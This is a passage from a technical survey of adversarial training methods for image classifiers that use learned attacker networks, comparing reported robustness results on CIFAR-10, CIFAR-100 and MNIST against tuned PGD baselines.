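These networks differ greatly in strength when they attack a fixed classifier. PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1.32%, and the larger image-fed network came close to that, while the noise-fed network reduced it only to 45.27%. In joint training, however, the networks gave almost the same results, and the label-fed network, with its ten patterns, did slightly better than the rest.

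Wang and Yu suggest that the results were similar because all four networks have similar expanding halves. They also found that step sizes and the number of updates affected the outcome more than architecture did. Another possibility is that the classifier learned much the same thing in all four runs, namely to resist slowly changing patterns that work on many images at once. If so, the image-fed attackers made little use of the image during joint training, even though they could exploit it against a fixed classifier.

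The table also raises a problem for the main result. The 64-filter attacker has the same architecture as the one in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, yet accuracy under PGD was 33.38% in the table and 44.28% in that experiment. Wang and Yu do not explain this 11-point difference, which is larger than any difference among the four attackers and more than three times the attacker network's lead over PGD training. One favorable run with a small classifier is weak evidence that the method is better than PGD training.

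### The black-box argument

Wang and Yu put more weight on black-box attacks, which they think their attacker resembles. Only the finished network resembles a black-box attacker, though. During training, the attacker's updates use gradients computed through the classifier, which an outsider would not have.

They tested black-box robustness with transfer attacks from a second copy of each classifier, trained from a different random start. They also included ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on perturbations computed in advance against a fixed network. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under 10-step PGD perturbations from three copies, with direct PGD attacks for comparison:

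| Training method | Ordinary copy | PGD-trained copy | Attacker-trained copy | Direct PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.88% | 75.06% | 55.34% | 1.32% |
| PGD | 74.23% | 55.72% | 73.09% | 41.16% |
| Attacker network | 79.48% | 74.04% | 66.74% | 44.28% |
| Ensemble | 85.19% | 67.41% | 70.98% | 11.35% |

The attacker-trained classifier's lowest accuracy under a transfer attack was 66.74%, compared with 55.72% for the PGD-trained classifier. Part of the difference comes from the PGD-trained classifier's low accuracy before any attack, which was 75.30%. Perturbations from the other two copies lowered it by only one or two points.

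However, the ensemble-trained classifier weakens the case for joint training. Its lowest accuracy was 67.41%, marginally better than the attacker-trained classifier's, even though its training perturbations never changed. Wang and Yu say that neither method is clearly better against black-box attacks. The ensemble-trained classifier had only 11.35% accuracy under a direct PGD attack, so a classifier can do well against transfer attacks and still have almost no white-box robustness.

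Transfer attacks usually worked best when the copy was trained with the same method as the target. Wang and Yu infer that keeping the training method secret could be an important part of a defense. Secrecy helps only until an attacker guesses the method, and there are few methods to try.

### The naive attacker

In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) call the image-only design the "naive attacker" and compare it with networks that also receive the classifier's gradient. Their naive attacker is a stack of convolutional layers and residual blocks that keeps the image at full resolution and ends in tanh. They trained a 34-layer wide residual network against it on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

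The jointly trained classifier reached 94.53% clean accuracy and 0.01% accuracy under PGD-20, roughly what ordinary training would have produced. Jiang and colleagues report the worst of five runs, so 0.01% may not be typical. But a classifier trained with a smaller version of the attacker, which reduces the image's resolution partway through, did no better. Its accuracy was 28.44% under FGSM, 0.01% under PGD-20 and 0.00% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.05%.

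Transfer attacks gave similar results. Jiang and colleagues computed 10-step PGD perturbations on an ordinarily trained network and applied them to other classifiers. A classifier trained against the smaller naive attacker kept 25.95% accuracy, compared with 5.60% for an undefended one and 84.73% for a PGD-trained one. The training helped somewhat, but most of the vulnerability remained even when the attack didn't use the classifier's gradients.

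Jiang and colleagues give two related explanations: the naive attacker receives no information about the classifier it is supposed to fool, and its training is severely unstable. With the same data and classifier architecture, attacker networks that also received the classifier's gradient trained stably and produced far more robust classifiers.

Nearly the same design led to 44.28% accuracy under PGD in Wang and Yu's main experiment but 0.01% here. One test used 10 PGD steps and the other 20, but that can't account for a gap this large. Wang and Yu also included clean images in the loss, used smaller classifiers, penalized the attacker's gradient and ran five attacker steps per batch. The extra attacker steps are the most likely cause, because they give the attacker more chances to adapt to each change in the classifier. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time on CIFAR-10, so this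 remains a guess.

### Random noise and an optimal-transport objective

*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) changed both the attacker's input and its goal. The generator starts from a random vector of 640 numbers, as many as the features the classifier computes just before its final layer. One fully connected layer turns the vector into an 8×8 grid with 64 channels, and three convolutional layers expand the grid into a perturbation for a 32×32 color image.

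The generator does not receive the image, the label or the gradient. Baytaş and Deb left out the image because they wanted varied perturbations and worried that an attacker conditioned on one image would settle on a single subtle change to it. Leaving out the image also saves the computation an encoder would need. The drawback is that the generator cannot tailor its perturbations, so a given random vector produces the same pattern for every image.

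They also rejected tanh because its flat regions can cause numerical trouble and because, in their runs, it pushed most perturbation values to exactly −1 or 1, which left little variety. Instead, they clip the output to the range from −ε to ε, and then clip the perturbed image to valid pixel values.

Neither reason is fully convincing. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation always lies at a corner of the allowed cube, so a strong attacker would likely push its outputs to the limits. Clipping also makes the gradient exactly zero once an output value passes ε, whereas tanh still passes back a small gradient. Clipping does make it easier for the generator to produce intermediate values, but this suits variety better than strength.

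The larger change is the training objective. Most attackers raise the cross-entropy loss, but this one moves the classifier's internal features. Let h(x) be the 640 features of image x. For a batch of n images, the generator maximizes the optimal-transport distance between the clean and perturbed features:

$$D=\min_{T}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}T_{ij}\,\big\|h(x_i)-h(x_j+\delta_j)\big\|_2^2$$

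The matrix T describes a matching between clean and perturbed images. Its entries are nonnegative, and if all images are weighted equally, each row and column sums to 1/n. D is the lowest average squared distance any matching can achieve. Baytaş and Deb approximate it with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast iterative method.

Suppose two images have one feature each, with clean values 0 and 10. If perturbations shift these to 3 and 13, the best plan matches each image with its own perturbed version, and D = (9 + 9)/2 = 9. If the perturbations instead swap the features, the first image moves to 10 and the second to 0. The classifier then gets both images wrong if the feature determines the class, but D = 0 because the best plan matches each clean image with the other's perturbed version. The objective therefore rewards perturbations that shift the whole batch, and it can miss attacks that exchange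 images between classes.

For each batch, the program updates the generator once, recomputes the perturbation and then updates the classifier. The classifier minimizes the sum of D and the cross-entropy loss on the perturbed images, so it also learns to keep clean and perturbed features close. Baytaş and Deb add label smoothing, which trains the classifier to give less confident outputs.

Baytaş and Deb checked whether the perturbations stayed varied by generating them from 100 random vectors for each CIFAR-10 test image at 174 points during training. The average distance between clean and perturbed features fell over time, as it should when a classifier becomes more robust. The spread across the 100 vectors did not shrink, so the generator kept using its random input.

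On CIFAR-10, the method reached 94.17% accuracy on clean images and 57.50% under PGD-20, but its accuracy fell steeply under stronger attacks. Most of the gain came from D, the term added to the classifier's loss. When Baytaş and Deb removed D from that loss and left the generator's objective unchanged, accuracy under PGD-20 was 24.55%. When they kept D but trained the generator to maximize cross-entropy, it was 52.01%. The generator's objective mattered more on SVHN, where accuracy was 29.29% with cross-entropy and 60.53% with optimal transport. The experiments don't include a version that replaces the learned generator with random noise, so it is unclear how much the attacker network itself contributes.

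### Learning about the classifier only through weight updates

All these attackers share a weakness, which is easiest to see in the attacker's update rule. Take an image-fed attacker that maximizes the classification loss, and let gᵢ be the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels of the perturbed image xᵢ + εG_φ(xᵢ). By the chain rule, one gradient step with step size η_G on a batch of B images is

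$$\phi\;\leftarrow\;\phi+\frac{\eta_G\,\epsilon}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(\frac{\partial G_\phi(x_i)}{\partial\phi}\right)^{\!\top} g_i$$

The classifier appears only in gᵢ. PGD would apply this gradient directly to image i. Here, the program averages the contributions of all B images into one small change in the shared weights, then discards the separate gradients. As in the linear example, a change in the classifier therefore affects the attacker's output only through later updates to φ.

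The program also saves less computation than the single forward pass suggests. Each attacker step needs gᵢ, which takes a forward and a backward pass through the classifier to compute, as a PGD step does. Wang and Yu's five attacker steps per batch therefore need about as many passes through the classifier as five PGD steps, plus the attacker network's own computation.

The first round of Hamm and Mehra's repeated FGSM training shows how quickly an outdated perturbation loses its effect. On MNIST at η = 0.2, FGSM initially caused a 93.3% error rate. Retraining reduced the error rate on those same perturbations to 1.1%, but newly computed FGSM perturbations raised it to 81.6%. A full round of retraining changes a classifier much more than one update does, so an attacker network that trains alongside the classifier will usually be less outdated than these perturbations were.

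The jointly trained attacker can still be badly outdated by the end of training. Wang and Yu froze their finished CIFAR-10 classifier and trained a new 64-filter attacker against it, and accuracy fell from 91.08% to 53.68%. The new attacker had the same architecture and kind of input as the original, so this type of attacker could have produced a strong attack all along. Joint training either never found that attack or failed to keep the classifier robust to it. The same test lowered the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy only from 75.30% to 71.26%.

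AttNet failed because it could not represent strong enough attacks. Joint training did teach the CIFAR-10 classifier to resist AttNet's attacks, since a new AttNet caused an error rate of only 23.9% on it. Wang and Yu's attacker could represent strong enough attacks but didn't keep using them against the classifier. A larger network helps with AttNet's problem, but it does not by itself make the attacker adapt faster.

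Attacking a fixed classifier is easier than attacking one that is still being updated. *GENADA* (2026), a framework for attacking time-series classifiers, trains a generator against a frozen classifier and applies the generator several times in a row, feeding each perturbed series back in. Its main theorem bounds the shortfall from the best attack by two terms, the generator's approximation error and the optimization error that remains after training. Because the classifier is frozen, longer training can reduce the optimization error, and no classifier update undoes that progress.

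Two recent methods are meant to give an attack current information about the classifier without computing the input gradient each time. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) fits a linear regression that predicts the gradient from a hidden layer's activations, which the forward pass computes anyway, and takes an FGSM-style step. The activations change as soon as the classifier does, but the regression coefficients remain fitted to an earlier version of it, so they would need regular refitting in adversarial training.

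*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the learned attacker with a small set of attack directions, recomputed at every training step. In its experiments on 784-dimensional inputs, removing seven attack directions from the perturbations eliminated about two thirds of the adversarial effect, while removing seven random directions eliminated almost none. Training took about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. Multi-step adversarial training was substantially more robust at large budgets, because its perturbations can use all 784 dimensions.

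## Attackers that read the classifier's gradient

Giving an attacker network the classifier's current gradient keeps its attacks up to date as the classifier changes, but obtaining that gradient already takes as much computation as FGSM. The attacker is therefore worth training only if it produces better perturbations from the gradient than FGSM does by taking the gradient's sign.

### The Generative Adversarial Trainer

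Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, built an attacker network that receives a gradient and no image:

$$\Delta=\nabla_x F_y(x),\qquad \delta=G_\phi(\Delta)$$

Here F_y(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Since the cross-entropy loss is −log F_y(x), the gradient of the loss equals −Δ/F_y(x). Δ points in the direction that increases this probability, so the attacker network has to learn to reverse it. The network has six 3×3 convolutional layers, two 1×1 layers and a tanh output. Its output at each pixel depends on the gradient in the 13×13 patch around that pixel.

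There is no fixed perturbation budget. Instead, the attacker minimizes the correct-class probability plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation:

$$L_G = F_y\big(x+G_\phi(\Delta)\big)+c\,\|G_\phi(\Delta)\|_2^2$$

The network produces huge perturbations if c is too low and none if it is too high, so Lee and colleagues had to search for a workable value. If F_y were linear near x, L_G would be smallest at δ = −Δ/(2c), which is an ordinary gradient step, so anything the network adds beyond a rescaled gradient has to come from the curvature of F_y. This step is longer for images where the probability changes steeply, whereas FGSM perturbs every image by the same amount. Lee and colleagues see the variable size as an advantage, since some images are much easier to fool than others.

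They tested this on undefended CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers. They froze the classifier, trained the attacker at several values of c, and compared it with one-step gradient attacks of the same size. When the perturbations were small, the attacker network lowered accuracy more than the one-step attacks did. This is decent evidence that a network can use a single gradient more effectively than a fixed formula does.

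Joint training alternates one attacker update with one classifier update, and the classifier's loss weights clean and perturbed images equally. Lee and colleagues argue that the attacker stays close to its best if the classifier changes slowly enough. Their learning rates don't fit that argument well. They used Adam with a learning rate of 10⁻³ for the classifier and 10⁻⁶ for the attacker. Adam's steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the classifier's weights could move about a thousand times as far per update as the attacker's. Receiving the classifier's gradient as input probably helped the attacker make up for some of this difference.

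The clearest benefit was in clean accuracy. These are averages over 50 runs with a deliberately small classifier:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.48% | 44.32% |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | 78.49% | 46.29% |
| One-step gradient perturbations, maximum norm | 78.12% | 45.16% |
| Attacker network | 80.33% | 50.44% |
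| Attacker network and dropout | 81.62% | 50.71% |

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so a gain of 6 points on CIFAR-100 is surprising. The perturbations may have worked mainly as data augmentation for a network that had no other protection against overfitting.

There is much less evidence on robustness. Lee and colleagues attacked their classifiers only with one-step gradient perturbations, computed either on the classifier itself or on a separate undefended network. The jointly trained classifier did better than an FGSM-trained one in these tests. But a classifier can resist one-step attacks and still fail completely under PGD, as Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained classifier did.

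### Two networks with different losses

Wang and Yu object that this scheme has no single minimax objective. The attacker minimizes the correct class's probability, F_y, plus a penalty on the perturbation's size, while the classifier minimizes cross-entropy without a size penalty. The two losses can therefore rank perturbations differently. Lowering F_y from 0.9 to 0.8 improves the attacker's loss by 0.1 and raises the cross-entropy on the perturbed image by 0.12. Lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01 improves the attacker's loss by only 0.01 but raises the cross-entropy by 0.69. As a result, the attacker concentrates on images that the classifier still gets right and largely neglects those that contribute most to the classifier's loss.

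As a result, the saddle-point reasoning for zero-sum games doesn't apply. If training converges, neither network can improve its own loss by a small change, but the classifier may not have minimized its worst-case loss. I don't expect this to do much harm in practice, because on any single image a lower probability always means a higher loss.

Wang and Yu also complain that the gradient input ties the two networks' updates together in a complicated way. The classifier's update shows the difficulty. Its weights θ now affect the loss on a perturbed image along two routes, because they also determine the gradient that the attacker receives:

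$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\delta}$$

The second term needs second derivatives of the classifier, which take a lot of computation. It would also reward the classifier for producing gradients that lead the attacker to weak perturbations, which is gradient masking. The simplest remedy is to drop the term and treat δ as a constant, as PGD training does.

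### One gradient and three forward passes

The gradient-fed attackers of Jiang and colleagues share one loss with the classifier. They write the training as a bilevel problem, meaning an optimization problem with another one inside it:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+g_{\phi^*}(A_i)),y_i\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \phi^*\in\arg\max_\phi\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+g_\phi(A_i)),y_i\big)$$

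A_i stands for whatever the attacker g_φ receives about image i. The naive attacker receives only the image, while the one-step gradient attacker receives

$$A_i=\big[x_i,\;\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\big]$$

For a color image, the attacker's input has six channels, three for the image and three for the gradient. The attacker has the same full-resolution layers as the naive attacker. Assuming two convolutions in each residual block, it has roughly 1.5 million weights.

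Training on one batch takes three forward passes. The first runs the clean images through the classifier, and a backward pass then computes the gradient with respect to their pixels. The second runs the images and gradients through the attacker, which outputs the perturbations. The third runs the perturbed images through the classifier and computes the loss. A backward pass from that loss supplies the gradients for both networks, which move in opposite directions:

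$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\frac{\alpha_2}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\phi\,\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\alpha_1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

B is the batch size, and α₁ and α₂ are the two learning rates. As written, the second update treats δ_i as a constant. Each training step takes two forward and two backward passes through the classifier, as in FGSM training, plus one forward and one backward pass through the attacker.

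Jiang and colleagues give another reason to improve the inner search. If the perturbation is far from the true maximum, the classifier's gradient there can point against its gradient at the maximum, so an update that lowers the measured loss may raise the worst-case loss.

### Two steps with shared weights

The two-step attacker applies the same network twice, as Jiang and colleagues describe:

$$\delta_i^{(0)}=g_\phi\big(x_i,\;\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\big)$$

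$$\delta_i=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta_i^{(0)}+g_\phi\big(x_i+\delta_i^{(0)},\;\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^{(0)}),y_i)\big)\Big)$$

The second call receives the partly perturbed image and a new gradient computed at that image. Both calls use the same φ, so the attacker is a recurrent network of length two. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two steps because training a longer chain requires backpropagation through every call.

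The formula limits how much the second step can correct. Each call can change a pixel by at most ε, so if the first call moves a pixel to +ε, the second can bring it back to zero but can't take it to −ε. A full reversal would require the first call to make a small change. Because the two calls share their weights, only their inputs can make them behave differently.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

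The classifier and the budget are the same as in the naive attacker's test. The classifier is a WRN-34-10 trained for 100 epochs. Jiang and colleagues tested it with 20-step and 100-step PGD, both with a step size of 0.003, and with 100 iterations of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The figures are again the worst of five runs.

| Dataset | Training perturbations from | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner |
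|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | – |
| | One-step attacker | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 53.50% |
| | Two-step attacker | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 57.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 62.68% | 23.75% | 22.06% | 25.95% |
| | One-step attacker | 62.18% | 28.67% | 26.69% | 29.65% |
| | Two-step attacker | 60.95% | 31.03% | 29.75% | 32.28% |

Giving the attacker the classifier's gradient made a very large difference, since the classifier trained with the naive attacker had only 0.01% accuracy under PGD-20. The second step added another 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on CIFAR-100 but slightly reduced clean accuracy.

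Twenty PGD steps were not enough to measure the robustness of these classifiers. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered the accuracy of the one-step CIFAR-10 classifier by 3.5 points and that of the two-step one by 2.2. The Carlini-Wagner attack was weaker than PGD-20 in every case, so its results add little evidence of robustness. A search over 100,000 random perturbations per CIFAR-10 image reduced accuracy far less than the gradient attacks did, leaving it at 82.67% and 83.10%. This is evidence against the crudest kind of gradient masking, in which random search beats PGD.

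### A better-tuned PGD baseline

Jiang and colleagues did not train the PGD baseline for CIFAR-10. They took the 47.04% figure from earlier work, which they credit to Mądry and colleagues, whose own paper reports 45.8% under PGD-20. The published version, *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2021), still concludes that their method is more accurate and takes less computation than existing adversarial training. By then, two other groups had shown that PGD training could do much better than the old figures.

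Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy in PGD training peaks soon after the first learning rate cut and then declines, even while the training loss keeps falling. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%, so saving the classifier at its peak gained 8 points. They picked the peak using the test set, which slightly inflates this gain.

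Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, varied the training settings on WRN-34-10, the architecture that Jiang and colleagues used. The most important setting was weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small:

| Weight decay in PGD training | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
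| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Jiang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0002. At that setting, PGD training gives 52.08% accuracy under 10-step PGD, about level with the one-step classifier's 51.17% under PGD-20. With a weight decay of 0.0005, PGD training gives 52.19% under AutoAttack, while the two-step classifier had 52.12% under PGD-100, a weaker test. The learned attackers' lead over PGD training on CIFAR-10 therefore looks like the result of a weak baseline. However, classifiers trained with learned attackers might also do better with more weight decay, so the comparison doesn't prove that PGD training is superior.

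The CIFAR-100 result is more reliable, because Jiang and colleagues trained that baseline themselves on the same schedule. Training too long still seems to have lowered the baseline's accuracy, though. Rice and colleagues measured 28.1% accuracy under 10-step PGD at the best point in training and 21.4% at the end, and the baseline's 23.75% is closer to the second figure. The one-step attacker's 28.67% roughly matches PGD training stopped at its best point. The two-step attacker's 31.03% is about 3 points higher, but the setups differ too much to be sure that such a small gap is real.

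### One small recurrent network for every pixel

Xiong and Hsieh's attacker is much closer to PGD. It comes from learning to learn, a line of research that uses one network as the optimization algorithm for another problem. As Xiong and Hsieh recount, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to supply the updates for tasks such as training an image classifier. Learned optimizers of this kind have had trouble with long runs, where gradients passed back through many steps can explode. Adversarial training is an easier setting because each search lasts only about ten steps and the searches are very similar.

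The line-search experiment on MNIST motivated the learned optimizer. The line search starts with a large step size and halves it until the loss rises by at least 0.0001 times the step size times the squared length of the gradient. Training with line search also raised accuracy under ordinary PGD by 1.4 points, to 88.71%. A learned optimizer might get the same benefit without trying several step sizes each time.

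At step t, the optimizer receives the loss gradient g_t for one color value of one pixel, together with a hidden state h_t of ten numbers that summarizes the earlier gradients at that position. It computes

$$h_{t+1}=\tanh(Ug_t+Wh_t),\qquad \delta_t=\tanh(Vh_t)$$

$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x'_t+\delta_t\big)$$

where Π returns the image to the ε-ball. U and V have 10 entries each and W has 100, for a total of 120 parameters. The program applies these 120 numbers separately to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each with its own hidden state. Two positions with different gradient histories can therefore move by different amounts, while PGD moves both by exactly α.

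As written, these equations leave the image unchanged in the first step, because the hidden state starts at zero and so δ₀ is zero. But in Xiong and Hsieh's loss curves, the learned optimizer is well ahead of PGD in the first few steps, so their code probably computes δ_t from the updated state.

An ordinary recurrent network would add a constant, called a bias, inside each tanh. Xiong and Hsieh removed both biases. The search should come to rest near a maximum inside the ε-ball, where the gradient approaches zero, but a bias b in the output would still move every pixel by tanh(b) at each step. If b were 0.01, ten steps would shift each pixel by 0.1, more than three times the CIFAR-10 budget, even with no gradient. Training could in principle drive the biases to zero, but Xiong and Hsieh thought this unlikely over such short searches. Without biases, a zero gradient and a zero state give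 a zero step, and reversing the sign of every gradient reverses every step. PGD has the second property, but it doesn't slow down as the gradient shrinks because it uses only the gradient's sign.

### Rewarding early progress

The optimizer's training objective counts the loss after every step, with later steps weighted more heavily:

$$L(\phi)=\sum_{t=1}^{10} t\cdot\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x'_t),y\big)$$

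The weights add up to 55, so the final step accounts for 18% of the total and the first for 2%. Xiong and Hsieh found that including the earlier steps worked better than counting only the final loss, because it teaches the optimizer to raise the loss quickly. The final loss alone would match the classifier's objective more exactly, since the classifier trains only on the finished perturbation. After each batch, φ takes a step that increases L and θ takes a step that lowers the loss at x'₁₀. Unlike Jiang and colleagues' attackers, this one uses as many gradients per image as 10-step PGD, and training takes about twice as long as PGD training.

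### TRADES and the worst-case results

Xiong and Hsieh tested the optimizer with two training objectives. One was the standard min-max objective. The other was TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019 to control the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

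The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalizes any difference between the classifier's outputs on the clean and perturbed images, whether or not it labeled the clean image correctly. A smaller λ puts more weight on robustness.

The TRADES search has to start slightly away from the clean image. At x' = x_i, the two outputs are identical and the second term is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. An optimizer without biases would never move from there. Xiong and Hsieh therefore first add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the image.

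The accuracy reported for each classifier is its lowest under five attacks: 10-step PGD, 100-step PGD, Carlini-Wagner, the learned optimizer and an attacker network from another method. VGG-16 is a convolutional network without residual connections.

| Dataset and classifier | Objective | PGD search: clean | PGD search: worst case | Learned optimizer: clean | Learned optimizer: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
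| MNIST, small network | Standard | 99.17% | 94.28% | 99.20% | 95.51% |
| | TRADES | 99.52% | 95.50% | 99.46% | 95.80% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Standard | 81.11% | 40.75% | 81.22% | 42.89% |
| | TRADES | 78.08% | 45.95% | 80.76% | 47.23% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | Standard | 86.28% | 45.13% | 85.92% | 45.98% |
| | TRADES | 85.89% | 52.68% | 84.21% | 54.11% |

The learned optimizer did better in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Such a consistent gain is unlikely to be luck, and Xiong and Hsieh trained the baselines themselves. They also saw gains of about a point on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes, but every classifier's worst-case accuracy there was about 6% or less, because the test budget was five times the training budget and training lasted only two epochs.

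With TRADES on the wide residual network, clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points while worst-case accuracy rose by 1.4. Lowering λ also reduces clean accuracy and raises worst-case accuracy, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the search improved. Both accuracies rose on VGG-16, which is more convincing evidence.

All of these gains are small next to the effect of weight decay. The PGD-trained wide residual network had 46.64% accuracy under 10-step PGD, 10 points below the best PGD-trained one in Pang and colleagues' table. Their retuned TRADES, which used an ordinary PGD search, reached 85.48% clean accuracy, 57.45% under 10-step PGD and 53.80% under AutoAttack. Xiong and Hsieh's best classifier had 84.21% clean accuracy and 56.35% under 10-step PGD. A learned optimizer might still add a point of accuracy when the other settings are well tuned, but these experiments can't confirm it.

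### What the network adds to the gradient

The gains in attack strength are clearer than the gains in robustness. The table compares learned attackers with PGD on the same four CIFAR-10 classifiers, all wide residual networks. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The short PGD runs use 20 steps in the first two rows and 10 in the others.

| Target classifier | Gradients the learned attacker uses | Learned attacker | Short PGD run | PGD-100 |
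|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the one-step attacker | 1 | 49.68% | 51.17% | 47.72% |
| Trained with the two-step attacker | 2 | 52.71% | 54.32% | 52.12% |
| PGD-trained | 10, recurrent optimizer | 45.41% | 46.64% | 45.13% |
| TRADES-trained | 10, recurrent optimizer | 53.00% | 54.28% | 52.68% |

The one-step attacker used a single gradient and lowered accuracy more than 20 steps of PGD did. It had an advantage because it attacked the classifier it had trained with, but the test images were new to both networks. The two-step attacker came within 0.6 points of PGD-100. The amortization gap in accuracy is therefore small once the attacker receives the gradient, at least relative to PGD.

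A two-pixel example shows how one gradient can be enough. Suppose that changing the pixels by a and b changes the loss by

$$a+0.1\,b-3ab$$

and that each change can be at most 0.1 in size. At the clean image, the gradient is (1, 0.1), so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.1, and the loss goes up by 0.08. The best choice is to raise the first and lower the second, which increases the loss by 0.12. PGD with steps of 0.025 gets there, but it starts by raising both pixels, turns around after the second step and needs eight steps in all. The term −3ab does not appear in the gradient at the clean image. But if neighboring pixels interact in this way in most images, a network can learn the pattern from other images and output (0.1, −0.1) immediately.

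Jiang and colleagues' convolutional attacker can learn such patterns because it receives the image and the gradients of neighboring pixels. In one example, a picture of a cat, its perturbation is visibly smoother than those of FGSM and PGD. Xiong and Hsieh's optimizer treats each position separately, so it can't represent interactions between pixels directly. It can only respond to the fall in the second pixel's gradient, from 0.1 to 0.025 and then to −0.05, by reversing direction sooner than PGD.

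The recurrent optimizer's 120 parameters seem to encode how to search well more than the weaknesses of a particular classifier. Xiong and Hsieh used the optimizer from one joint training run against classifiers trained by other methods, and it still beat 10-step PGD. It also kept working beyond the ten steps it had trained for. On a PGD-trained VGG-16, 40 steps lowered accuracy to 40.70%, compared with 40.75% for PGD-100. If the same optimizer works on several classifiers, it may not need to train alongside each one. A fixed rule with a well-chosen step-size schedule, such as Auto-PGD, might provide much of the benefit.

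A better optimizer can't make up for a poorly chosen loss. On the TRADES-trained VGG-16, the learned optimizer and PGD-100 both left about 48.3% accuracy, while the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, left 45.9%.

A classifier trained against the one-step attacker is most usefully compared with one trained by a single-step attack with a random start, since both methods send each batch through the classifier twice. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with the random-start method of Wong and colleagues for 15 epochs, using the same weight decay as Jiang and colleagues. It reached 82.19% clean accuracy and 47.47% under 10-step PGD, while the classifier trained against the one-step attacker reached 85.84% and 51.17% under 20-step PGD. The attacker network may account for these gaps of about 4 points, but Jiang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, which could explain part of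 them. They also trained an FGSM classifier, which would have been a better control, but they report its accuracy only under transfer attacks.

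## Attackers trained to produce varied perturbations

Jiang and colleagues' attackers return one perturbation for each image, so if the classifier is vulnerable to perturbations in several directions, it trains on only one of them at a time. Suppose perturbations A and B cause losses of 2.0 and 1.9, and an update on A lowers A's loss by 0.5 without affecting B's. The worst loss falls only to 1.9. If the attacker picks A or B at random, an update lowers each loss by 0.25 on average, and the worst loss falls to 1.75.

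This advantage is temporary if the attacker always finds the current maximum. Such an attacker would switch to B for the second update, and both methods would then reach the same losses, 1.5 and 1.4. But an attacker network may need many updates to switch, and training omits B until it does. Variety therefore helps mainly when the attacker adapts slowly or misses some of the maxima.

The idea of training attackers to produce varied perturbations goes back at least to *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017), which proposed training with several attacker networks, each aimed at one wrong class, and replacing any network that stopped fooling the classifier with a new one aimed at another class. Later methods get variety from a single network by giving it a random vector z along with the image.

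### Making the attacker use its random input

Adding the noise z does not guarantee variety. If the attacker maximizes only the classifier's loss, its best output is the strongest perturbation it can produce, whatever the value of z. *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* (2019) reports a similar problem in image generation, where generators conditioned on an input often ignore their noise. In the extreme case, the output depends only on the conditioning input, according to *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019).

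Both papers add a reward for outputs that change with the noise. For an attacker network, the objective for one image becomes

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{z,z'}\left[\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+G_\phi(x,z)),y\big)+\gamma\,\frac{\|G_\phi(x,z)-G_\phi(x,z')\|}{\|z-z'\|}\right]$$

where z and z' are two independent random vectors and γ sets the weight of the reward. The second term is zero if the network ignores its noise. Dividing by the distance between z and z' means that very different random vectors have to produce very different perturbations to earn the same reward.

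The weakness of this reward is that it counts every pixel equally. An attacker can increase it by varying pixels that hardly affect the classifier, which adds variety without exposing any new weakness. *NAG* (2017), a method for attacking a fixed classifier, avoids some of this by measuring distance in the classifier's internal features h:

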